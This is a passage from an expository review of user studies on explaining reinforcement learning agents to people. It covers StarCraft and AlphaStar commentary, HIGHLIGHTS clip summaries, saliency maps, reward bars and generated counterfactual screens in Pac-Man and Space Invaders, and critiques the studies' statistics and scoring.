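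People given both explanations may have struggled because of the amount of material, so the result doesn't show that combining two kinds of explanation is harder in itself. People with only saliency maps saw one row of maps, for the action the agent had chosen, while people with both explanations could look at four rows, one for each possible action. With four actions, six types of reward and five maps for every bar, there were 24 bars and 120 possible maps. A version with both explanations but only one row of maps might have been much easier.

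The researchers suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they need one, so they don't have to study bars when there is only one enemy to attack. But this might not have helped at decision 4, where the people who expected the agent to defend the city had no obvious reason to think they needed help, because their prediction made good sense to them.

### A professional player presented as an AI

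StarCraft II is far more complicated than the tank game, which was simple enough for viewers to consider every decision. Two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and send out scouts, because each can see only part of the map. A professional may take several hundred actions a minute.

For *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), Penney, Dodge and colleagues recruited 20 students who had played StarCraft for at least ten hours, again excluding computer science students. On average, they had played for 140 hours. They worked in pairs, so that they would talk about what they saw, and studied a recording of a 16-minute game. They could pause it, rewind it and look anywhere on the map. The screen labeled the two players "Human" and "CPU1", and the researchers told the students that CPU1 was an AI still in development, with some flaws.

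CPU1 was actually a professional player called ByuL, recorded playing another professional, Stats, at a major tournament. The researchers used deception because they could not find an AI that played well enough at the time. The experiment can therefore show what experienced players look for when they believe they are watching a trained agent, but not whether people understand a real one.

The participants generally believed that the player was an AI, and they could make almost any behaviour fit that belief. One said of the player's rapid actions that "he must have been programmed to spam". Another noticed that the player was good at spreading creep, a ground covering that speeds up its army, and explained that "because he is an AI he does it well". When the play seemed human, one participant thought this might be "the AI trying to act like a human".

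These remarks suggest that the label influenced how people explained the play. They don't show how much, because there was no comparison group who knew that both players were human. Such a group might have noticed many of the same things but attributed them to talent or habit.

### What the pairs asked and what they missed

The pairs asked each other 202 questions during the game, and 148 were about what was happening, such as which units a player had or where one had gone. Only 21 asked why a player had or had not done something. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies of other AI systems had found that people often wanted answers to "why" questions. Two pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, so the totals are a poor guide to a typical pair. But the other eight pairs rarely asked why either, and five of them never did.

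About half of the "why" questions followed something unexpected, like a large army sitting unused in a corner. When the play looked familiar, people recognised it. One remarked of the player's army that "the Zerg is doing what they normally do". Relying on familiarity is sensible for an experienced player, because a standard opening usually has a standard purpose, but it could be a mistake with a trained agent. The Amidar agent in the earlier experiments looked as though it was dodging enemies in the usual way, and nothing in its ordinary play would have prompted anyone to ask why.

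The researchers also asked the pairs to write down every event they considered critical to the outcome. The pairs listed 228 events, mostly about building or fighting. Eight of the ten pairs included expansions, in which a player builds a new base to collect more resources. There were eight expansions in the game, and only one pair noted them all. Five pairs missed the last one, at 13 minutes and 45 seconds, when there were hundreds of objects in the game. Some also missed one at a minute and a half, when there were only 13 objects.

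In nine cases, the researchers could identify something that had drawn people's attention away from an expansion, and in eight of those it was units that were fighting or looked as if they might. Fighting also drew attention away from scouting. The pairs noted scouting as important early on, but almost stopped mentioning it once the fighting began at around five minutes, although both players continued to scout. Scouting shows what a player is trying to find out, so a viewer who misses it could easily misunderstand a later attack.

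The pairs could pause and rewind, but that took time and gave them more to remember. Three pairs got through the 16-minute game in less than 22 minutes. The two slowest took about an hour, and one of them was the pair that found all the expansions. Noticing everything relevant would be even harder in a video shown once at normal speed, as in many studies of viewers.

The participants often judged the quality of the play correctly, even when they were wrong about what kind of player they were watching. Two pairs observed that the supposed AI had fallen behind on upgrades, and professional commentators on the same match made the same criticism. Participants were not asked to name the player's goals, and their understanding was not scored, so the study doesn't show how accurate their mental models were.

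### When the player was a real agent

By 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. It had learned first from recordings of human games and then by reinforcement learning. MaNa won a later exhibition game, after DeepMind had made AlphaStar control the game more like a human does. In 2021, Penney, Dodge and colleagues analysed how commentators and MaNa tried to make sense of these games, both live and when studying the recordings, in *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*.

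The commentators often treated a departure from normal human play as a mistake at first. Good players usually put about 16 workers on the minerals at a base, and the game's display gives 16 as the full number. AlphaStar regularly used more than 20. They initially thought this was wasteful but changed their minds as AlphaStar kept winning. During the exhibition game, when MaNa had 21 workers himself, the commentator Artosis wondered whether "maybe all of us have been undermaking probes" (probes are workers).

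Artosis later went through the recordings, repeatedly compared the players' incomes, and found that AlphaStar's extra workers did bring in more. He also suggested that they made it easier for the agent to withstand losing some workers in a raid, and gave it spare ones to send to its next base. These are all good reasons for a player to make extra workers, but we can't tell from them which, if any, led AlphaStar to learn the habit. To find out, one would need to change the game, for example by preventing raids or new bases, and see whether the agent still made as many.

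The agent's wins could also make people see too much purpose in its play. In the fifth game, AlphaStar put a pylon, a cheap support building, inside MaNa's base. Artosis at first called it "as worthless as anything could ever be". After about eight minutes of study, he decided that it had distracted MaNa's units and was "a worthwhile sacrifice". MaNa laughed when he saw the pylon, but he came to suspect a "master plan", largely because he was losing four games to none. When he watched the recording, he thought the agent's choices had made no sense and that he should have won.

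MaNa had also been looking for consistent habits in an opponent that may not have had any. Players usually block the entrance to their base with a wall of buildings, but AlphaStar seldom did. When it built a wall in the third game, after two games without one, MaNa was baffled and said, "I don't see any tendencies." A likely reason is that "AlphaStar" was a team of agents with five different network configurations. A viewer could have described each game accurately and still been wrong to attribute them all to one player with one strategy.

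Artosis knew he risked inventing reasons for AlphaStar's moves. He had often seen its units walk forward, turn back and then turn round again, and he could find no good explanation. "You don't want to just rationalize everything," he said. The students in the tank game could compare their predictions with the agent's next move, but Artosis was explaining moves he had already seen, in recordings he couldn't change.

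## Three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: choosing clips, adding saliency maps, adding reward bars

Artosis could pause and replay whole games while he tried to work out what AlphaStar was doing, but viewers in most experiments see only a few short clips. A short set of clips chosen to represent how an agent plays is called a strategy summary. Researchers ran a series of experiments with Ms. Pac-Man agents to test whether choosing clips carefully helps people understand an agent, and whether adding saliency maps or reward bars helps them further.

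### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

A video of a self-driving car on an empty motorway reveals little about what it would do if another car cut in. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore proposed picking out the moments when the agent's choice makes a big difference to its future reward. They measure the importance of a situation s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

which is the Q-value of the best available action minus that of the worst.

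Suppose the character is in a quiet corridor, where going left has a Q-value of 5.0 and going right 4.8. The importance is 0.2, because the agent expects to do almost as well either way. A little later, a ghost closes in from the right. Going left is still worth 5.0, but going right is now worth only 0.4, so the importance is 4.6. The method would choose the second moment over the first.

Amir and Amir ran each agent through 50 games and kept the five most important moments, at least 50 timesteps apart. They showed each moment in a 40-timestep clip so viewers could see what happened before and after it.

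The most important moments may all be alike, so a second version of the method, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also takes diversity into account. For example, a summary with room for three clips might already hold two narrow escapes from ghosts, with importances of 4.6 and 4.2, and a clip of the agent eating a power pill, with an importance of 2.5. The agent then has another narrow escape, with an importance of 3.9. The basic method replaces the least important clip, the power pill, with the new escape, so the summary shows three escapes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape only with the clip most similar to it, which is one of the other escapes. The new escape is less important than that clip, so HIGHLIGHTS-DIV leaves it out and keeps the power pill.

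To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose the agent they would want playing on their behalf.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If people were right 60% of the time with random clips, HIGHLIGHTS would raise that to about 78%. The odds with HIGHLIGHTS were 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game, which misled people when they compared the best agent with the worst. The best agent seemed to take more risks early on, and people judged it worse for that.

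A second experiment, with 48 people, confirmed the advantage over random clips. The diverse version beat the basic one only on the hardest pair, the agents with 200 and 400 games of training. Participants often explained their choice by pointing out that a ghost caught the weaker agent in one of its clips.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. When they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, HIGHLIGHTS made them more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary may think it is enough because they don't know what it left out.

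### Why an important moment may not reveal a goal

These three agents differed in how long they had trained, and nobody asked the participants what any of them was pursuing. A clip that shows an agent's skill may reveal little about its goal. The formula measures how much a choice matters for one agent, not how well it distinguishes one possible goal from another. A narrow escape gets a high score and looks the same whether the agent is pursuing dots or power pills.

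Still, the Q-values come from the agent's own training, so the method also tends to find moments when the agent is close to what it was rewarded for. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* applied the same formula to its reduced version of Pac-Man. The important moments showed the character right next to food when the objective was to eat all the food, and fairly close to the ghost when the objective was to hunt it. Five clips of an agent turning aside for power pills give a viewer a strong hint about its reward.

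An agent's Q-values can also lead the method to choose poor clips. A badly trained agent may not have learned that a moment is dangerous, so its summary could leave out the mistakes that a viewer most needs to see. *I Don't Think So* (2021) raises a related problem. Two agents will probably rate the same situations as important, and if they act alike in those situations, their summaries will look alike even when one agent is much better overall.

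That paper proposes choosing moments when two agents would act differently. *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations* (Amitai, 2023) reports that people compared agents better with these clips than with HIGHLIGHTS. This is also the right principle for identifying goals, but it requires a second agent, which someone trying to identify a single agent's goal may not have. HIGHLIGHTS needs only the agent itself, and researchers still use it as a baseline, as in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

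### Three agents and four groups of viewers

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained three deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man for 5 million steps each, with a different reward for each agent, and asked people about the agents' strategies. The regular agent earned reward in line with the game's score. The power pill agent earned reward only for eating power pills. The fear-ghosts agent had the regular reward plus a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

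The researchers recruited 133 people online (a preprint of the paper gives 134) and divided them into four groups. Two groups saw clips chosen by the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS, and two saw clips picked at random from the agent's play. In each pair, one group also saw a saliency map over every frame. A summary had five clips, each showing one moment with the ten steps before it and the ten after. That is about three seconds per clip, or 14 seconds of play per agent.

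The researchers changed the importance formula because some of the nine joystick actions in this version of the game do the same thing. In many places, "left" and "up-left" both send the character left. Two of the three agents hardly used certain actions, so they never learned accurate Q-values for them. If "up-left" has a meaningless value of −3.0 in the quiet corridor above, the original formula gives the corridor an importance of 8.0, more than the encounter with the ghost. The researchers instead subtracted the second-highest Q-value from the highest, which brings the corridor back to 0.2.

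This creates the opposite risk, that the new formula will skip a moment any viewer would consider vital. If an agent has learned good values for both "left" and "up-left", the gap between them will be close to zero even when going left is the only escape.

### Saliency maps made by tracing relevance backwards

The saliency maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses the network's internal calculations and does not alter the screen. It starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and treats it as an amount of "relevance" to share out. Each unit in the last layer passes its relevance back to the units that fed into it, and this repeats layer by layer until the relevance reaches the pixels.

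One common rule shares the relevance in proportion to each unit's contribution:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ ] Rₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance of unit k in the later layer, aⱼ is the output of unit j in the earlier layer, and wⱼₖ is the strength of the connection between them. The raised plus sign means that negative contributions count as zero. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 3, and its three inputs contributed 4, 2 and −3. The third counts as zero, so the first input receives two thirds of the relevance, or 2, and the second receives 1, which keeps the total at 3.

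In Ms. Pac-Man, this rule highlighted nearly every object on the screen. Huber and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule in the layers that scan the picture for patterns, where each unit passes all its relevance to its largest contributor. In the example, the first input would receive the full relevance of 3. The researchers laid the resulting maps over the video in green, and they mostly highlighted the area around the character.

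The saliency maps show only positive contributions, so they omit some information that would help people identify the agent's goals. A ghost that appears bright on the map adds to the agent's estimate of future reward somewhere in the network, but the map doesn't mark objects that lower that estimate.

The researchers also checked the saliency maps by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The maps depended on what the network had learned, but not enough on the last two layers, which turn features detected on the screen into a value for each action. A map for "left" would therefore look much like a map for "right", and a viewer could hardly use it to work out why the agent went one way and not the other.

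### What people chose, wrote and compared

Before the study, two of the researchers decided how many points a participant would gain or lose for choosing each of the six objects as important to an agent's strategy.

| Agent | Choices that earned a point | Choices that lost half a point | Choices that lost a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power pill | Pac-Man, power pills | None | Normal pills, normal ghosts, blue ghosts, cherries |
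| Regular | Pac-Man, blue ghosts | Normal pills, power pills, normal ghosts, cherries | None |
| Fear-ghosts | Pac-Man, normal ghosts, blue ghosts | Normal pills, power pills, cherries | None |

The best possible total for the three agents is 7. The next table gives each group's average, along with the number of times out of three that people picked the higher-scoring agent when they compared two. (The paper gives some of the comparison results as proportions, which are converted here.)

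| Group | Object choices (best possible 7) | Correct comparisons (out of 3, guessing gives 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.5 | 1.63 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 0.73 | 1.95 |
| Chosen clips | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Chosen clips with saliency maps | 2.55 | 2.13 |

Carefully chosen clips clearly improved the object choices, both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). They also improved the comparisons when people saw no maps (p = 0.014); those who saw random clips did little better than guessing. With maps, the difference in comparisons was not significant (p = 0.18).

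The object scores are low, however, and they don't measure whether people could tell the agents apart. Someone who answered "Pac-Man and blue ghosts" for all three agents would have scored 4, well above the average of any group, and someone who answered only "Pac-Man" each time would have scored 3. The scoring also combines agents' goals with their sources of information. Power pills earn a point because they are the power pill agent's goal, but Pac-Man earns a point because the researchers considered his position the agents' main source of information. A participant who thought the question was about goals had little reason to name Pac-Man.

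The researchers also counted how often people named each agent's particular goal, which is closer to the question of what an agent is pursuing. People who saw the chosen clips named it more often, in both their object choices and their descriptions. One wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!" This is the study's best evidence that a good choice of clips helps people identify goals. But everyone in the two groups shown chosen clips saw the same summary of each agent, so this evidence rests on 15 clips, whereas the random groups saw ten different sets.

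Saliency maps brought no significant improvement on any measure. With random clips, they may have made the object choices worse, since the average fell from 1.5 to 0.73. The researchers tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035. They had not predicted harm, so the drop may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that adding an explanation is harmless.

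The maps came closest to helping with the written descriptions. An independent coder sorted the statements in each description into groups, and participants gained a point for each correct group and lost one for each wrong group. With chosen clips, the average total for the three agents was 1.50 without maps and 2.13 with them (p = 0.088). Even with maps, participants averaged less than one point per agent.

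The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to people writing that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. That answer earned a point for every agent, and anyone could see it on the saliency map, where the green was mostly around the character. It may correctly describe the information the agents used, but it is the same for all three, so it can't help distinguish an agent that pursues power pills from one that avoids ghosts.

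### Why people made so little use of the maps

Participants had to justify their answers, and most relied on what they had seen the agent do. In the groups with saliency maps, fewer than one in three justifications of the object choices mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer justifications of the comparisons did. One person wrote that "the green highlights didn't seem to help much".

Part of the problem was how the saliency maps were presented. The green areas moved with the video, and one participant found them too small to follow. The researchers had blended each map into the next to reduce flicker, and people could pause the video at any time, but this was not enough to solve the problem.

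The saliency maps were also hard to interpret. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its attention was spread over many parts of the screen, because it seemed to be taking in more information, when it actually had not yet learned what mattered. The mistake is understandable, since people who watch the whole board usually play better.

People who had taken an AI course or done AI research may have found the maps more useful. With chosen clips, those who saw maps got 2.5 of the three comparisons right on average, compared with 1.6 for those who did not. But there were only four or five such people in each group, and the researchers did not test the difference.

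They also raise the possibility that an agent doesn't attend to its goal on the screen the way a person would. If the power pill agent navigates using the area around the character, an accurate saliency map will be bright there and dark at the power pills. People who read the map well may then be less likely to guess the goal than people who read it poorly.

### Reward bars instead of saliency maps

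Yael Septon, Huber and colleagues replaced the saliency maps with reward bars, which split a Q-value into named parts, as in the tank game. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports two experiments, one with Ms. Pac-Man and one with a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. The researchers removed people who rushed or failed an attention check, which left 159 participants for Pac-Man and 127 for the car.

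The Pac-Man agents earned 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, and from 20 to 160 for each blue ghost, and lost 10 for dying. The researchers weighted these rewards differently for each agent. The last column shows the order of preference they counted as correct.

| Agent | Normal pills | Power pills | Blue ghosts | Dying | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pill | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Normal pills, power pills, blue ghosts |
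| Power pill | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Power pills, then the other two equally |
| Blue ghost | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | Blue ghosts, normal pills, power pills |

The four cars earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the rightmost lane. For example, "Fast and Furious" earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right.

The four groups again differed in whether they saw chosen or random moments and whether they saw an explanation. The groups without reward bars watched short videos. The other groups saw a still picture of each moment with the bars below it, because the researchers thought people would need time to read the bars. For each pair of rewards, participants said whether the agent cared more about one or cared about both equally, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

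People with reward bars answered significantly better than people without them, both in Pac-Man (p < 0.001 in every comparison) and with the car (p between 0.014 and 0.018). Using HIGHLIGHTS to choose the moments helped only in Pac-Man, and only among people who watched videos (p = 0.002). When people had reward bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall.

The researchers think that choosing the moments still helped when an agent's preference was slight. They give two examples.

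| Correct answer | Random videos | Chosen videos | Random pictures with bars | Chosen pictures with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Furious car prefers speeding up to changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Blue ghost agent prefers blue ghosts to normal pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

The evidence for this is weak. The researchers picked these examples from many questions, and the margins of error are wide. On the Pac-Man question, no group did better than guessing.

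Reward bars made people more accurate than well-chosen clips did, but no more satisfied. In Pac-Man, the two groups that saw bars and the group that saw chosen clips all gave average satisfaction ratings of just under 5.4 out of 7. As in Amir and Amir's experiments, people's satisfaction with an explanation was a poor guide to how much it had helped them.

### Did the bars explain the agent or supply the answer?

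The researchers suggest several reasons why reward bars worked where saliency maps had not. One is that bars directly show what the agent expects to gain, whereas a viewer has to work out how a bright patch on a saliency map affects the agent's choice. Another is that the agent uses the numbers in the bars to choose its actions, while a saliency map is reconstructed afterward and may be wrong. They also mention that still pictures are easier to study than moving ones.

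The bars' directness probably explains most of the result, but also makes it less impressive. Participants had to rank normal pills, power pills and blue ghosts, and the bars were labeled with those same names. In Huber and colleagues' study, nothing on the screen named an object or ranked it. A fair comparison would give both kinds of explanation to people doing the same task, as Anderson and colleagues did with the tank game. The bars helped more than the maps there too, although the bars' names again came from the reward function.

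The answer key also gave an advantage to people who saw the reward bars. The researchers could not infer the Pac-Man agents' preferences from the rewards, so they based the key on the Q-values and actions they observed for each agent over several full games. The bars show Q-values, so someone who ranked them by height would have had a good chance of matching the key without understanding anything about the agent.

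The blue ghost agent provides a rough test of whether the bars help mainly by displaying the answer. Its Q-values for blue ghosts and normal pills were close, although the weight on ghosts was a hundred times as large, so the bars did not make the answer obvious. Among people who saw chosen moments, those with bars did about as well on this question as those without (31% and 30%), which is consistent with that explanation.

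A bar can also be tall because many pills are within reach, even if each is worth little to the agent. Suppose the normal pill agent can easily reach 30 normal pills, worth 1 each, and one power pill, worth 5. Leaving aside discounting and ghosts, it expects 30 from the normal pills and 5 from the power pill, so the first bar is six times as tall as the second. But if it could have only one more pill of either kind, it would take the power pill. "Cares more about" could refer to the larger expected total or to the pill the agent would choose. The key lists normal pills first, which is reasonable for an agent that spends most of its time eating them, but a viewer who answered "power pills" would not simply have been wrong.

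How much the accuracy of the bars mattered is less clear. A perfectly accurate saliency map might also have failed, since most participants ignored the maps or couldn't interpret them. Testing whether accuracy mattered would require showing people misleading bars and seeing if they did worse, which neither study did.

The effect of still pictures is just as uncertain, because nobody saw pictures without bars. The people with bars did better even though they couldn't watch the agent move, which suggests that the bars were very informative for this task. But they could also study each moment for as long as they liked, and Huber and colleagues' participants might have learned more from the saliency maps if they could have done the same.

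In Pac-Man, the researchers showed bars only for the action the agent chose, because many of the nine actions overlapped. Viewers could see that the agent expected a large reward from normal pills if it went left, but not whether it expected the same reward from them if it went right. If it did, the tall bar for pills would not explain why the agent went left.

Later work tried to supply this missing comparison. Amitai describes "contrastive highlights", which show two clips side by side. One follows the action the agent chose, and the other simulates a different action, such as its second choice. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, found that people did significantly better when they saw these clips together with reward bars, which show what the agent expects to gain, than when they saw either alone.

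## Showing viewers an altered screen on which the agent would have acted differently

Researchers can also show viewers a counterfactual state, which is a screen altered as little as possible so that the agent would have acted differently. This differs from a clip of an action the agent turned down, which shows a different move in the same scene.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Pac-Man agent whose detour on the way to a pill could be explained by a nearby ghost or by a failure to learn the shortest route. On the altered screen, which has no ghost, the agent turns right and takes the shortest route. This suggests that the agent knew the way and detoured because of the ghost. It also suggests that survival was not the agent's only goal, since an agent that cared only about surviving would have no particular reason to head for the pill once the ghost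 was gone.

Saulières found only five methods that explain an agent's action with a counterfactual state. Two of them use neural networks to draw altered Atari screens, and researchers have tested both on viewers.

### How a network draws the altered screen

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained one network to compress each screen into 16 numbers and a second to redraw the screen from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. The second network tended not to use the probabilities, because the 16 numbers alone could be enough to redraw the screen. So they trained the first network to leave out anything that would reveal the agent's action, and the second network had to get those details from the probabilities. Changing only the probabilities then produces a similar screen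 with different details.

The new probabilities have to be ones the agent might really produce, because simply setting one action to 100% can lead to unrealistic pictures. The researchers start from z₀, a compressed version of the agent's own internal representation of the screen, and search for a nearby point z that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′))

where p(a′) is the probability of the desired action a′ at z. The first part keeps z close to the original, and the second falls as the desired action becomes more likely. Raising p(a′) from 0.2 to 0.8, for instance, lowers the second part by about 1.4, so the change is worth making if it adds less than 1.4 to the squared distance.

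Huber and colleagues' method is simpler. They adapted StarGAN, a system that translates pictures from one visual style into another, much as one might turn a horse into a zebra without changing the background. They treated screens on which the agent goes left as one style and screens on which it goes right as another. One network translates a "left" screen into a "right" screen. A second network evaluates whether the result looks like a real screen and classifies it by action. The first network must also translate the picture back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

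### A Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship

Olson and colleagues first checked whether their altered screens looked real. Thirty people rated Space Invaders images on a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, altered screens 4.00, and screens from a cut-down version of the method 1.93. The 0.97-point difference between real and altered screens was not statistically significant.

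They then asked 60 people to tell a normal agent from one that could not see its own ship but scored almost as well. They had tried other flaws, but several were too obvious. An agent that could see only half the screen stayed in that half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers.

Participants played the game for five minutes and watched each agent play one full game. They then said which agent had a malfunction and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next, they studied ten screens from each agent, each shown with an altered version and a picture highlighting the differences, and ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their ticks and answered the same questions about the malfunction again.

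Half the participants saw generated screens, and the other half saw real ones. To find a real screen for each original, the researchers searched 25 million saved frames for the closest match on which the agent had acted differently.

| Answer | Generated screens: before | After | Real frames: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the flawed agent | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 (90%) | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 (47%) |
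| Chose the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Named the flaw correctly | 0 | 18 (60%) | 0 | 5 (17%) |

Only the generated screens clearly helped people find the flawed agent, although the researchers write at one point that the real frames also helped significantly. Even the closest real frame often differed from the original in many ways, such as having far more aliens, and participants could not tell which difference mattered.

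The ship never moved in the flawed agent's generated screens, so participants could find the flaw by noticing the one object that always stayed the same. The chart made this easier, but it can't explain the result by itself, because the people who saw real frames also had a chart. As with the Breakout agent that used hint pixels, participants learned what information the agent lacked or used, and nobody asked them what it was pursuing. They also knew that one agent had a flaw, and they had a list of four possibilities.

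### Three Pac-Man agents and 81 viewers

Huber and colleagues wanted to know whether altered screens could also help people understand an agent's strategy. They trained three Pac-Man agents. The first earned the game's usual rewards, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. The second earned rewards only for eating power pills, and the third earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive.

Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play, as still screens with the agent's action written above. One group saw only these screens. The other two groups could also move a slider that turned each screen into an altered version, made with Olson and colleagues' method for one group and the newer method for the other. For each agent, participants chose up to two of six objects as most important to its strategy. They earned a point for choosing only the right object (blue ghosts,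 power pills or normal ghosts), though they could add Pac-Man without penalty.

The average score out of three was 0.8 without altered screens, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the newer one. The newer method did significantly better than both no altered screens (p = 0.001) and the older method (p = 0.038). The researchers had expected the older method to mislead people, but it seems to have helped a little. They tested only whether it lowered scores (p = 0.953), so a test of whether it raised them would have given a p-value of about 0.047.

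None of these scores is high. Someone who answered "blue ghosts" for all three agents would have scored 1, which is above the average for people who saw no altered screens.

The researchers recruited 30 people for each group but analysed 30, 28 and 23. They excluded some people for never looking at the altered screens, which only two of the groups had. This may have removed less careful participants from those two groups but not from the third. The exclusions can't account for the whole difference, because the newer method's group would still have averaged about 1.27 if all seven of its missing people had scored zero.

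Participants also compared the agents in pairs and chose which should play for them, once to score more points and once to survive longer. The altered screens did not improve their choices, perhaps because this task also requires knowledge of the game. The agent rewarded for staying alive survived for about 6,490 steps on average, compared with about 700 for each of the others, but it scored only 944 points, compared with 2,036 for the agent with the usual rewards.

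People who saw the older method's screens were less satisfied than people who saw none, with average ratings of 3.20 and 3.77 out of 5 after the first task (p = 0.004). The newer method probably lowered satisfaction too. The researchers tested only whether it raised satisfaction and got a p-value of 0.996, so a test for lower satisfaction would have given about 0.004. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the pictures, and one wrote that the pictures "would have worked better if there were fewer or no artifacts".

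### Screens that were often wrong about the agent

Validity was a bigger problem than visual flaws. Huber and colleagues measured it by giving the altered screens back to the agents and counting how often the agents took the intended action. The last column of the table shows how often a random action would match the intended one, given five possible actions in Pac-Man and six in Space Invaders.

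| Agent | Older method | Newer method | Random action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, usual rewards | 28% | 59% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, power pills | 20% | 49% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, staying alive | 20% | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% | 17% |
| Space Invaders, can't see its ship | 17% | 53% | 17% |

For four of the five agents, the older method's rate was within two percentage points of random. Its training never checks how the agent responds to the finished picture. In the newer method, the network that judges the pictures learns to imitate the agent's choices. The network can still differ from the agent, so a picture that passes the network may fail with the agent.

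Some failures may have come from the test. The agents take in four frames at once, but both methods generate only one. Huber and colleagues copied that frame four times, so the agent received input in which nothing moved. *SAFE-RL* (2024) criticises this step because it may mislead about what the agent would do. Copying ordinary frames four times and counting how often the agent's chosen action changed would show how much this mattered.

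Olson and colleagues chose not to judge their screens by how likely the agent was to take the intended action, because this probability can be high for pictures that obviously don't come from the game and for pictures with changes too small to see. That is a good reason not to rely on the probability alone, but by their own definition, a screen is a counterfactual state only if the agent takes the intended action on it.

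People could learn from the altered screens even though the screens were often wrong. In Space Invaders, viewers only had to notice that the ship never changed, which they could do even if the agent would not have taken the intended action on any of the screens. Something similar may have happened in Pac-Man. The networks learned from real screens paired with the agent's actions, so they should tend to alter things that vary with those actions. If ghosts keep disappearing from an agent's altered screens, a viewer has some reason to think that ghosts matter to the agent, even if removing them would often not have changed its move.

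A viewer who has learned which object matters may still not know how the agent responds to it. Huber and colleagues argue that explaining a strategy requires showing which objects need to change and how, but their scoring covered only which objects.

The text above each altered screen presented the intended action as the agent's, and participants had no way to tell which of these statements were false. The validity rates come from much larger sets of screens, so the accuracy of the 15 that each participant saw may have been higher or lower. At the average rates for the Pac-Man agents, about seven of the 15 would have been wrong with the newer method and about 12 with the older one.

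### A generated picture compared with a real change

When researchers edit the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues did by moving the bricks in Breakout, they can resume play and see what the agent does. They can't resume play from a generated picture, which comes with only a single predicted action. A generated picture may also show something impossible. One of Olson and colleagues' pictures from Seaquest has two submarines, although the player controls only one, and Saulières points to an altered Ms. Pac-Man screen with no Ms. Pac-Man on it.

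The methods also look only for changes that would alter the agent's action. If the agent would have taken the same detour without the ghost, that would be good evidence that it was not avoiding the ghost, but the methods would not show the viewer that case. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes showing people cases like this, where the agent makes the same choice even though the situation has changed.

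Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, used real play instead of generated pictures. A second program steered the agent to parts of a small grid world that it would not normally visit, and the researchers then filmed what the agent did on its own. Every situation was therefore one the agent could reach. Viewers were tested on recognising how the agent would continue from an unfamiliar starting point and on predicting whether it would succeed. Those who saw these videos did better on one of the two tests than those who saw ordinary or specially selected play.

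*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) compared the newer picture method with a search through the moves available in the game, using a five-by-five grid in which an agent has to shoot a dragon. The agent took the intended action in all the altered states the search found, compared with 58% of those the picture method produced. However, the search found a suitable state in only about 75% of cases, often because a well-trained agent would never take the action in question.

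They then tested 121 people. Those who saw states from the search predicted the agent's next action correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw states from the picture method (p = 0.0185). A more accurate method may help people predict what the agent will do, but here a large improvement in accuracy raised correct predictions by only 5 percentage points.

Participants also had to say which of two agents would keep costs low and which would finish quickly. One agent had learned to walk around walls to save costs, while the other chopped through them to save time. This question is closer to asking what the agents were pursuing, and guessing would be right half the time. People who saw states from the search were right 53% of the time and the others 59%, which was not a significant difference. Even accurate altered states did little to help people tell what an agent preferred.

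### Explanations that made people more confident or more accurate

In *ACTER* (2024), Gajcin and Dusparic went from single altered states to whole sequences of actions. They showed 60 people examples of a simulated car crashing on a motorway. Half the participants saw which earlier action the car could have changed and what it could have done instead to avoid the crash. The other half saw only which action it could have changed. Everyone then had to work out how the car could have avoided new crashes.

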